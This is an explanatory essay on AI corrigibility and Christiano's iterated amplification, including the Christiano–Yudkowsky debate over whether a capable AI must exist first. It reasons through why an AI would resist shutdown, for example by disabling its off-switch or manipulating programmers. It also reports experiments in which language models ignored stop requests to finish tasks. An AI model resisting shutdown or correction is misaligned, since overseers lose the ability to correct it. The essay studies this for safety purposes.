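# Must a capable AI exist before it can be made corrigible? The order of capability and corrigibility in alignment strategy

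## What are corrigibility and iterated amplification?

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. Iterated amplification is a plan that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed in the 2010s for training AI systems to do work too complicated for any human to judge. In each round, the current AI helps a human train the next one. Christiano counts on every AI in the series staying corrigible, so that people can still find and fix problems. This raises the question of whether a capable AI must exist before anyone can make it corrigible, or whether by then it might be too late.

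### Two meanings of corrigibility

Programmers can correct ordinary software by stopping it, changing it and starting it again, and the software does not resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) notes that the AI systems of its day could be corrected in this way, and asks what would happen once a system could notice the attempt and interfere. It calls an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". The paper also sets out formal conditions, but the core idea is that programmers can switch the system off or alter it without the system obstructing or deceiving them.

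Suppose an AI agent is sorting a family's photo library and starts merging albums that should stay apart. The owner tells it to stop. An agent that is corrigible in the narrow sense stops, even though half the albums are still unsorted, and lets her change its instructions.

Christiano (2017) uses the word much more broadly in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what the AI is doing, and remain in effective control of his resources. Respecting an off-switch is one small part of this. In the broad sense, the photo agent would warn the owner, before she noticed anything, that it has trouble telling her two nieces apart. It would show her the albums where it guessed and suggest a way to check the rest.

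Under the narrow sense of corrigibility, the human has to find all the faults. That is tolerable for photo albums, but much less so when the overseer can't check the AI's work alone. Iterated amplification sets out to create that situation, so Christiano's plan relies on the broad sense.

Neither sense of corrigibility means obeying whoever is typing. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes corrigible goals as ones that allow changes requested through designated channels. An agent that any passer-by could switch off would not be under its overseer's control. Corrigibility also differs from having good values. In one common use of the word, an AI is "aligned" when it tries to do what its overseers want. An AI that understood its owner's long-term interests perfectly might still lock her out of its controls because doing so served those interests best. That AI would be acting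 for her benefit, but it would not be corrigible. A corrigible AI may misunderstand what she wants, but she can correct it.

### Why a system might resist correction

The worry applies even to machines without a survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off.

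Suppose a chess program's only goal is to win as many games as possible, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running. There is a one-in-ten chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, before it plays any of them. If the program does nothing, it can expect 900 wins, but if it can disable the switch by giving up five wins, it can expect 995. Disabling the switch therefore serves its goal better, and the same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. The program also has a reason to resist a change of goal, since it would win no more chess games if it played only draughts from tomorrow.

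Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the term instrumental convergence for the general pattern in which many different agents have reason to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Two such aims are staying in operation and keeping the final goal unchanged. Bostrom thinks the second is more fundamental for software, which can make exact copies of itself and so has less need of any one running copy. Telling the system that its goal was a mistake does not help. Soares and colleagues explain that an agent that maximises one measure of success, U, and learns that its programmers meant another, U*, still judges the proposed change by U and so counts it as a loss.

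A simple program shuts down when someone presses the button because it cannot ignore the button. According to Soares and colleagues, resistance to shutdown becomes a problem once an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code, manipulating its programmers into not pressing the button, or building new agents that have no button. The ability that makes an AI useful therefore also gives it ways to resist, which is why the order of capability and corrigibility matters.

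Researchers dispute how far the argument reaches. It has exceptions, such as an agent whose goals include a preference about its own goals. Omohundro sets aside a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. Christiano suspects that the exceptions will be the normal case for powerful AI. He has in mind an "act-based" agent, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so its incentives need no delicate balancing. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad similarly observes that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and that staying switched on may serve one of them but not the whole set. The arithmetic above is sound for a single-minded maximiser, but whether training produces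 such maximisers is a separate question.

Experiments on language models give a mixed answer. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested whether thirteen models would allow a shutdown that cut a simple task short. In Thorstad's summary, the models were solving maths problems when a notice warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, the two OpenAI models resisted in 2 percent of runs or fewer, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by spelling out how to comply, which suggests that some of it came from confusion about what the experimenters wanted.

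Confusion does not explain every failure to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of computer work and gave seven newer models a tool for checking that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 percent of the time, depending on the collection of tasks. The worst single result was 11.7 percent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. In sessions of real developers' work, about three in five failures came after a check had confirmed the request, and the most common reason the models gave was that the task came first. That may not be the real reason, but it is the one Bostrom's argument would lead us to expect, because staying on is a means to finishing the task.

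The same experiment shows why the designated channel matters. Without the checking tool, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests the experimenters had hidden in files. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one, but also failed to comply with 23 percent of the genuine requests on the same set of tasks.

### How iterated amplification works

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to train it to behave in chosen ways and carry out tasks.

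To train an AI on a task, somebody has to show it good work or grade what it does. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from tasks where no human can do either, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. The usual fallback is a stand-in that is easy to measure. User satisfaction is one, and an AI that maximises satisfaction ratings may learn to manipulate the users. Iterated amplification replaces the stand-in with the judgment of a human who has AI help. Cotra (2018), in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lays out the loop:

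1. A human, H, trains a first agent, A0, to handle simple tasks as H would.
2. H takes on a harder task with many copies of A0 as assistants. H breaks the task into parts, hands them out and puts the answers together. This is the amplification step, and the resulting team is Amplify(H, A0).
3. A new agent, A1, learns to produce directly the answers that the team produces. This is the distillation step. A1 is a single model, so it is much faster and cheaper to run than the team.
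4. H now works with copies of A1, the next agent, A2, learns from that stronger team, and so on.

In symbols, A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))). The human keeps the same role throughout, and only the assistants change. Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in which a slow search found better moves than the neural network could find alone, and the network was then trained to predict the search's results. Unlike Go, which has a winner, iterated amplification has no outside score, and the only standard of a good answer is how H chooses to split up questions and combine the replies.

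One example, adapted from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), is the question "Is anyone attacking this company's network?" The logs from the network's many servers and routers are far too long for H to read, but H can judge a single line. A0 learns from H's demonstrations to say whether one line looks suspicious.

In the first round, H answers part of the question: whether anyone is attacking one particular server. Copies of A0 read the server's log line by line, and H decides whether the lines they flag together indicate an attack. H does the same for single routers. After enough of these cases, A1 can read one machine's log and reach the verdict without H.

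In the second round, H returns to the whole question. Some copies of A1 examine the servers, others examine the routers, and another considers how an attack on one might enable an attack on the other. H weighs their reports and answers the question. A2 then learns to answer the whole question directly. H never reads the logs in full, and nobody has an answer key.

The team's capacity grows quickly. A commenter on Cotra's essay calculated the growth for a case where A0 is useless and H has only two assistants in each round. A1 then does the work of one human. A2 imitates H working with two copies of A1, so it does the work of three humans. After n rounds, the agent does the work of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. This assumes that every agent imitates its team perfectly, but in practice the agents would make some errors.

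The published test of the method so far is modest. Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of H. The agents learned almost as fast as agents trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of answers. This is decent evidence that the loop can build up a skill from its parts, but not evidence about corrigibility, because the experiment had no human overseer and the agents had nothing to resist.

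Each agent is meant to learn corrigibility from its team as well as skill. In the second round above, H relies entirely on what the copies of A1 report. If they distorted their reports, H would decide wrongly and A2 would learn the wrong decisions. A commenter under Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) describes the intended remedy, in which each agent learns from H to be helpful and to keep the user in control, and passes that on, without ever needing a complete account of human values. The hope is that this behaviour is easier to learn than values and that small errors in learning it will do less harm. Christiano expresses this hope as a "basin of attraction" around corrigible behaviour.

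The researcher Steven Byrnes likes the aim but has always doubted that these training procedures would work well. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026), he keeps one idea from them, an AI that judges each plan by whether its supervisor, as she is now, would approve of it. A plan to deceive her fails that test even if the deception would later win her approval.

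### The question of order

How much the order matters depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom's categories, as the research group AI Impacts records them, range from minutes or days for a fast takeoff to decades or centuries for a slow one. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily do 100 percent. On either measure, a faster takeoff leaves less time to find and repair a fault in one system, and to test the repair, before a much more capable system arrives.

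One view is that corrigibility has to come before capability. Soares and colleagues think it important to understand how a system could reason in a way that permits correction before anyone builds systems able to resist or deceive their programmers. They would abandon a project that could not produce corrigible agents.

Another answer is that capability and corrigibility can develop together. Christiano and colleagues want the agent to learn its goal "at the same time that it learns to behave competently", and they contrast this with writing down a reward first and then training a capable agent to maximise it. Their agent starts by answering at random, and how H works shapes it from its first useful answer onwards.

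Corrigibility can also come after capability. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructs a safety layer that makes a utility-maximising agent corrigible, however advanced it is, and uses a mathematical model of such agents to prove that the layer works. The capable agent can then come from any source, as long as someone adds the layer before the agent can prevent it.

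## What do these proposals assume already exists?

Holtman's safety layer requires a finished agent. Iterated amplification can look like a similar plan, in which others build the capable AI and Christiano then works out how to make it corrigible. Some of his early writing can be read this way because it starts by supposing that AI researchers have already succeeded.

### The steering problem

*The Steering Problem* (Christiano, 2014) supposes that programmers have human-level mental abilities available as a "black box". They can give the box inputs and use its outputs, but can't rely on knowing how it works inside. The question is whether they could use it to write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities.

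Christiano's example is a program that runs an academic conference. Its programmers could list what makes a conference good, but the list would be very long. They could have the program imitate successful organisers, but then it would never do better than those organisers. If they had it maximise satisfaction ratings, it would design the conference to do well in quick surveys. A good human organiser avoids these problems because she cares how the conference turns out.

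Christiano makes the question precise by imagining a human named Hugh and giving the programmers boxes that match him at clearly defined tasks. One box answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, and its judgments are never predictably worse than Hugh's. Another learns from labelled examples and predicts the next label at least as well as he would. A third acts in an environment and earns as much reward as he could.

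The standard of comparison is H, a box that simulates Hugh. A program P is as useful as Hugh for a task X if people can efficiently convert every project that uses H to accomplish X into one that uses P. The new project must not take much longer, need much more computing power or human labour, or have significant extra side effects. Suppose a society runs its conference with ten copies of Hugh and then switches to P. If it has to hire five people to check P's decisions, P is not as useful as Hugh, even if the conference goes just as well. P must also remain as useful as Hugh if Hugh and the boxes become more capable.

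This set-up leaves aside where the boxes come from and what happens inside them. Each box is guaranteed to do its task, which rules out a box that answers well for a year and then starts to lie. In a follow-up, *The state of the steering problem*, Christiano lists dangers that would remain if someone solved the problem. Parts of a system might behave badly, or an agent trained on rewards might decide at a key moment that it cared about something else. He did not know how serious these dangers were. They are close to the ones that make people want corrigibility, so solving the steering problem would not show that a capable box was safe to use.

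In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano also calls the question itself imprecise and notes that the AI abilities that researchers develop may not resemble the boxes. He proposes starting from existing learning methods instead and looking for "scalable" control techniques, meaning ones that keep working as those methods improve.

His example of a technique that fails this test is a button the user presses to reward an AI for good work. The button works well enough with a weak system. But once the AI plans parties better than the user does, the user can reward only the plan that looks best, and a capable enough AI might trick or threaten the user into pressing the button. Copying human drivers fails in a different way, because a car that learns by imitation also learns the human delay in braking and so falls behind cars that learn from a stated goal.

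### Why start before the AI exists?

Christiano has argued against waiting for capable AI before working out how to steer it. Part of his argument in 2014 was that, if the problem is hard, many researchers who join at the last minute may achieve less than a few who started years earlier. He gave a stronger argument in November 2016, which depends on what kind of AI people build.

He meant prosaic AI, which is general AI that developers build by scaling known machine-learning methods, without new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent and thought nobody would know how to align the result. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, can produce an agent that is very good at earning a measurable reward, but researchers did not know how to use it to make an agent carry out human wishes.

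Christiano imagines an automated company that has learned in this way to maximise profit. Its shareholders can benefit as long as they control its hardware and reward. If the company becomes much more powerful than its shareholders and the police, the shareholders may lose that control.

The argument's central claim is that waiting would teach researchers too little. If developers reach general AI with known methods, by definition they discover no new principle of intelligence on the way, so they can't count on one to solve alignment. They will learn details, such as which design works best, and have a real system to experiment on. Christiano thinks this could make alignment research several times more efficient, but would not be enough for researchers who had no idea how to proceed. To people who say "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it", he replies that we may already know what the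 bridge will look like, and that if nobody can do useful work on it now, that is a bad sign for later.

He also gives an upper limit on what researchers lose by guessing the details wrong. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on which of several designs wins, and the most likely design has a 25 percent chance. If researchers study only that design, their work has a 25 percent chance of applying. Knowing the winner in advance would raise that chance to 100 percent, making their work at most four times as valuable. In general, the gain is at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

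Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible without first understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument for this. If they were right, he wanted to know early, because people would then have to rely on coordination instead of catching up on alignment later.

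His main bet has largely held up, since the most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks that developers scaled up without a new theory of intelligence. He was less accurate about how they would be trained. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but they now pretrain a model on text before applying it. He probably also underestimated how much researchers would learn from studying real systems. In the shutdown experiments, some apparent resistance turned out to come from confusion about instructions, which would have been hard to discover through theory alone.

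Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) describes finding concrete work to do today as a central challenge. The company's alignment team expects AI to have radically transformed the world by the time the risk of catastrophe is substantial.

### Why safe AI has to be competitive

Christiano wants safe AI systems to be competitive, meaning nearly as efficient and capable as the best AI that anyone could build by any means. He points out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because one can build a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much people have to give up for safety.

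Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) divides this requirement into two parts. Training competitiveness is about how much the system costs to make, so a method that took a hundred times the usual computing power would fail. Performance competitiveness is about how well the finished system works, so an assistant that needed permission for every email would fail even if it was cheap to train.

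Christiano sets the requirement because people gain more by skipping safety when it puts them at a large disadvantage. If every company agreed to use a safe but slow kind of AI, any one of them could get ahead by breaking the agreement, and when AI is very powerful, a few such companies might overtake all the others. Governments could enforce the agreement at home, but a cautious country would still risk falling behind a less cautious one. Christiano expects society to accept some disadvantage, but the larger it is, the more people depend on an agreement that is hard to keep.

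He would count a method as a success if its extra cost took a smaller share of the total budget as the budget grew. For example, if a $100 million system needed $10 million of safety work and a $10 billion system needed $100 million, the share would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Christiano accepts very little slowdown. One early idea for getting reliable answers from unreliable AIs was to train about a million of them and compare their predictions. In an exchange with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and added that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic about the plan as a whole, but he would have tolerated about a twentyfold slowdown.

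Because he can give up so little efficiency, Christiano can't choose a way of building AI just because it is easier to make safe. If he ruled out a technique that turned out to be important, other developers would use it and pull ahead. He therefore takes the field's methods as given and looks for a safe way to use them. Christiano (2017), in slides also titled *Scalable AI control*, starts with a "benchmark AI", which is whatever system works best, and asks for an aligned counterpart made from the same ingredients. The counterpart has to be nearly as efficient and remain so as the ingredients improve. Code on one slide begins "from capabilities import RL", which borrows a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm from code written elsewhere. The rest of the program is supposed to turn that algorithm into an aligned agent.

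Not everyone working on safety accepts the requirement. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano says that researchers at MIRI are more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing, such as copying a strawberry without causing much other damage, which he attributes partly to their greater pessimism. If full alignment can't be achieved, a narrow system that people can control looks more attractive, although its makers would then need a way to stop others from building stronger and less safe systems.

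The requirement may also be impossible to meet in full. A commenter on one of Christiano's essays thought it obvious that no single recipe could turn every possible AI into an equally efficient aligned one. Christiano expected researchers to find either such a recipe or a particular design that resisted alignment, with an explanation of why it did. He told AI Impacts that lacking a perfect recipe would not necessarily be very damaging, because people might still manage in nearly every case. He keeps the demanding standard partly because it is hard to predict how far behind an uncompetitive method would fall, and easy to be too optimistic.

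### Three ways to assume a capable AI

Critics who say that Christiano "assumes a capable AI" could mean that he imagines one to decide what to study, that his plan needs one as a component, or that he expects developers to finish one and add corrigibility afterwards. He does not accept all of these claims.

Christiano explicitly imagines capable AI in order to choose research problems. In *Scalable AI control*, he supposes that reinforcement learning will remain dominant, which he considers unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he considers implausible. He also guesses that AI would turn out fine even if nobody did any special work on controlling it. He compares himself to an engineer working on the safety of a future car, who can't just say that the finished car will have every reasonable safety feature, because her job is to think of those features. Such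 assumptions can lead researchers to the wrong problems, which is part of the dispute over research priorities, but they don't commit Christiano to a view on whether capability or corrigibility must be built first.

Christiano accepts in part that the plan needs a capable component. In *alba*, his published code for an early version of the plan, one function is meant to take a human and return an agent that is aligned with that human but much smarter. According to the notes that come with the code, it won't work until someone replaces a stand-in with a real algorithm for imitation and reinforcement learning. Another version replaces the learner with a simple memory that stores the human's answers and sends any new question to the human. That version runs, but Christiano wishes users "good luck getting it to do anything". It has the human and the procedure for splitting up questions, but achieves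 almost nothing without a real learner.

The missing part, though, is a learning algorithm, not a trained agent with human-level abilities. Christiano told critics that the first agent would be below human level and similar in kind to the AI of the time. Each new agent has to match a stronger team, so the demands on the learner rise with every round, and the plan eventually needs a powerful one.

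In the AI Impacts interview, Christiano suggests that even the learner could be replaced in the distillation step by an agent that only wanted money, if the overseer checked its work at random and paid for good work. But he mostly thinks about learning systems, and says his solution might be useless for other kinds of AI, though some of the same problems would probably come up.

Christiano rejects the idea of adding corrigibility to a finished system. His essay *The Steering Problem* comes closest to that idea, since it assumes black boxes that already have human-level abilities. When he republished the essay in 2018, a reader objected that it did not seem to fit the plan it introduced, because iterated amplification trains a system from the ground up instead of finding good uses for one that already exists. Another reader agreed that much of the plan relaxes the essay's assumption. In *Iterated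 Amplification*, the series that sets out the plan, the essay appears under "Problem statement", before the sections that describe a method. Even in 2014, Christiano hoped that the ability to build useful systems would grow alongside the ability to build capable ones.

In his replies to Yudkowsky, he wrote more explicitly that the aim is to keep each AI aligned as the series grows more capable, not to "abruptly inject" alignment into an extremely powerful system. Yudkowsky's objection still applies after this correction, because he thinks any learner able to imitate people well enough for the plan would already be dangerous.

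## Does the scheme need an aligned AI before it can start?

In a 2018 critique of iterated amplification, Yudkowsky objected that the plan can't begin without an aligned AI, which is what it is supposed to produce. Christiano answered the critique point by point.

### A dilemma about imitation

The objection starts from a feature of the plan that Yudkowsky admires. An AI that imitated a trustworthy person exactly would be as trustworthy as that person, but an AI that learns by maximising a score offers no such assurance. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program to check whether it solves the cube, but can't easily tell whether it does anything else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not write such a program.

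The problem is that a learner must be very capable to copy a person that well. Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation is usually harder than doing better. For example, building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A perfect imitator of people would need every human ability in addition to its own.

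If the developers' learner is powerful enough to imitate people faithfully, they have a powerful, unaligned AI before the plan has aligned anything. If the learner is weaker, its imitations will be inexact and may lack the good character of the people they copy. Assuming that the powerful learner will imitate people honestly means assuming that some other method has already aligned it, and Yudkowsky asks why the developers would not use that method directly. He concludes that iterated amplification can't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence".

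Christiano conceded much of this. He agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation, which he did not think was plausible, and he defended the weaker learner instead.

How much an inexact copy loses depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise the same. He would have no confidence in a copy that was merely good enough to fool human judges, because it could differ in any way that humans can't detect. He also doubted that developers could lower the standard of imitation far enough to make the learner safe. In his view, even an AI that could imitate people with an IQ of 90 for one day, well enough that the imitations stayed decent when organised into enormous teams, could do things without its overseers noticing.

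Christiano replied that weak imitations may be incompetent without being harmful. He thinks harm comes from an AI searching for ways to achieve something its overseers don't want. In the network-security example, the first assistant reads single lines of a log. If it misses half the suspicious lines, H may be unable to build a useful team from it, but the assistant is not working for the attacker. Christiano wants a training process in which a copy much less intelligent than the original loses its usefulness but stays aligned.

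To get this, he needs two more things, both of which he calls hard. One is "informed oversight", where a smarter overseer with access to the learner's internal workings can tell when an action serves a hidden purpose. The other is reliability, which means the agent behaves acceptably even in the worst case. Developers might achieve reliability by searching for situations in which the agent would misbehave, proving that there are none, or understanding its internals well enough to see why there are none. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either oversight or reliability was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own plan was doomed.

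Christiano's earlier idea was to achieve reliability by training a million predictors. When the predictors disagreed, a real person would do the task, and the developers would discard the predictors that had guessed badly. Yudkowsky estimated that this would take at least 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano believed that better mathematics could cut the number to a few samples per bad predictor, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons.

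### The first AI in the series

The two men had already argued about the starting point in a 2017 Facebook discussion that researchers were still quoting in 2022. Yudkowsky compared machine learning to natural selection, which favored genes that reproduced and accidentally produced human minds with aims of their own. He argued that a training process powerful enough to find something as complicated as human judgment could also produce a mind with its own aims inside the network. He called the problem "chicken-and-egg" because developers would need a safe AI to contain the one they were training.

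Christiano thought this was mostly right about people facing an arbitrarily large black box, but he was optimistic because they would have help from AI. He wrote that before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can build one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent improves a neural network through many small adjustments, so its ability should rise almost continuously. The smartest aligned AI that developers already have would then never be far behind the one they are training, and could help oversee it. In this picture, alignment is an inductive invariant, a property that holds at the first step and that every later step preserves.

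The first agent would be a subhuman AI like those of 2017, so Christiano challenged his critics to say what such systems could not do. An experiment might then disprove a claim that these systems could not take part in amplification, or that nobody could align them.

Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, answered with his best guess at Yudkowsky's reply. In this guess, an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would certainly help to build the next one, but people are unlikely to get it, because building even a very dull aligned AI takes a learner powerful enough to develop dangerous aims internally. Even if it worked, training a series of agents, each to imitate a slightly stronger team, would be slow, and someone else would build the IQ 200 system directly. Shlegeris also guessed that Yudkowsky would expect 2017's networks to help little. They would first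 need attention (a way of picking out the relevant parts of an input), memory and hierarchical planning, and the danger would arrive with those additions.

The claim that someone will skip the careful route is about competition, and it could be true even if the series would have worked. Only the claim about the first learner would make the plan circular. Christiano answered that amplification requires very little. The most important kind is letting a system think for longer, and he thought splitting a question into pieces would probably work with existing models.

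In another exchange in 2018, Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent may be neutral, in that it has no aims and can't try to sabotage the network it adjusts. It does leave odd faults, which he called "squiggles", such as ordinary-looking inputs that make a network go badly wrong. But he argued that in later rounds the developers rely on an AI to train its successor, and they can't assume that an AI is neutral, so they must already have aligned it. He did not expect gradient descent to align the first AI in the series, which would have to be very smart to do its job. He wrote that a person with an IQ of 100 would not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years.

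In the published version of the loop, gradient descent still does the training in every round, and the AI helps produce the answers that its successor copies. This limits what a bad AI can do, but the AI can still shape its successor through those answers.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the indirect approach, which he compared to building an aeroplane by breeding birds and tying them into ever larger flocks instead of learning aerodynamics. Christiano agreed that any safe way to amplify an AI could probably produce a safe AI without repeated training, though extremely inefficiently. On his account, repeated training makes a safe procedure practical but cannot make an unsafe one safe.

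### What AlphaGo Zero can show

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to predict the results of its own searches. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano treats the program as a model for his plan and suggests trying out candidate safety methods within its design. He told his critics that its success greatly weakened doubts about feasibility.

Yudkowsky thought the example left out what mattered, because the result of each game keeps the whole series directed toward winning. He imagined a network with no access to results, whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. Developers train a second network to directly produce the state that the first would reach after 100 cycles, run it onward from there, and repeat. If the original network would stop improving at some point, the series will stop there too, and the developers will have no signal that it has stopped.

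Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting H think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider that a strong objection, because he expected that people with enough time to think would reach good enough answers.

Another reason Go is a poor test of alignment is that people usually rate a Go program on a single scale, so they don't distinguish a program that plays badly from one that is trying to do something other than win (AlexMennen, 2018, *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*). AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a chain of imitators can improve far beyond its starting point, which some critics had doubted. But we can't learn from it whether a chain of capable agents would stay corrigible, because the program had no way to be incorrigible.

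### The argument as an induction

Let C(n) mean that the nth agent, A(n), is corrigible. Christiano's argument requires that C(0) is true and that C(n) implies C(n+1) for every round. Each round has two parts, and each part needs its own premise, so together with C(0) the argument has three premises.

| Premise | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: developers can make a first agent that is both useful and corrigible | Denies it, because a learner able to produce one is already dangerous | Accepts it, because the first agent is below human level and people can check it |
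| Amplification: if A(n) is corrigible, so is H working with many copies of it | Denies it as a general rule | Accepts it where the team gains ability without harmful optimisation |
| Distillation: an agent that learns from a corrigible team is corrigible | Denies it for inexact imitation | Accepts it only with informed oversight and reliability |

Yudkowsky objected to amplification because good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and must together invent an advanced technique for training neural networks. If none of them understands the technique, none can tell whether the team is using it for good or evil, so their good intentions don't affect the result. Christiano agreed that a team of aligned agents might carry out a harmful search that no member recognises, and that this would put the plan "back to square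 one". He wanted to find and test simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

The base case is easier to satisfy than Yudkowsky's objection suggests, though this helps Christiano less than it might seem to. In the 2018 experiments, the agent begins by answering at random, so the first team is in effect H alone. A random network is safe, but it is corrigible only in the sense that a calculator is, because it can't resist anything. Corrigibility begins to matter with A(k), the first agent that could resist. By that point the developers have A(k−1), which is nearly as capable and can't yet resist, to help them check A(k). If ability grows in small steps, Yudkowsky's charge of circularity fails, and his real objection is that this check won't be good enough.

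Christiano saw the dispute in much the same way. In 2018 he guessed that half of it was about whether agents can combine into a stronger agent without introducing new harmful aims, and the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent can guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. Neither half requires an aligned superintelligence at the start.

Modern practice has weakened his reply. A pretrained model has broad knowledge and considerable skill before any overseer has judged its work, so A(0) may already be capable enough to resist. Some optimists say the base case is settled anyway, because models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus are well aligned and can oversee slightly smarter ones. But an induction needs a stricter standard than "well aligned", and the models that Biyani and colleagues tested still ignored a small share of stop requests.

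Even a small risk of losing corrigibility in each round matters because it compounds over many rounds. If each round has a 99 percent chance of preserving corrigibility, and the rounds are independent, the chance that it survives 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Christiano hopes a basin of attraction will prevent this, with each agent helping to repair the errors it inherits.

### Trials of amplification

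The 2018 experiments show how the loop gains ability and where it loses some. In one task, the agent has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. To answer for eight shuffles, the program standing in for H queries the agent for the item's position after four, then for where an item in that position would be after four more. The agent learned the answer for four in the same way, from two. Christiano and colleagues found that the team of program and agent was slightly less accurate on each harder level than the agent had been on the level below, because the team needed several correct answers in a row. The agent was in turn less accurate than the team it imitated. These losses were small enough that the agent still learned all five tasks.

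Those questions came with a known way to split them, and the paper states that its results give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks in the same way. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), a group that included Christiano, tried a task closer to ordinary work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries at each level and compared the model's attempts. They did not have to read the whole book. Reading it would have made each judgment of a full summary more than 50 times as expensive.

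The model's summaries were sensible, and for about 5 percent of the books they matched human quality. More often they included important events but missed details or the broader context. The model also faced a distribution shift at higher levels, where it had to summarise its own earlier summaries, which differed from the ones it had trained on. Extra training on the lowest level generally improved the level above. The experiment advanced on the toy problems by showing that people can supervise work they have not fully seen. But a fixed rule did all the splitting, and nobody measured whether the model stayed corrigible.

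Models have since become able to take part much as Christiano expected, although they don't split tasks well without training or examples. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave several models long documents and the option of delegating to copies of themselves. Without special training, GPT-5.4 and two open models delegated only sporadically, and sometimes handed a helper the same question they had received. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better. In *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026), a system that prompts models to break problems down beat every rival system in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its scores fell by an average of 70 percent when the experimenters removed the worked examples of breaking problems down. This fits the 2018 design, in which the human supplies examples of how to split tasks.

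The benefit also depends on the task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) divides the work of operating a phone among agents that plan, decide and act. Removing this division cut success by about 26 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division did not significantly help on short, single-screen tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists two open questions about splitting tasks: which ones people can usefully split, and how to keep the overseer's purpose intact when they do.

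Shlegeris's guess about the missing ingredients was partly right. Useful helpers needed attention, and later models also gained ways to store information and make plans. Yet developers have used these models productively for years, which counts against the strong claim that any learner good enough to help is too dangerous to use. This is weaker evidence about the much more capable learners that Yudkowsky fears most.

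### Does the property survive each round?

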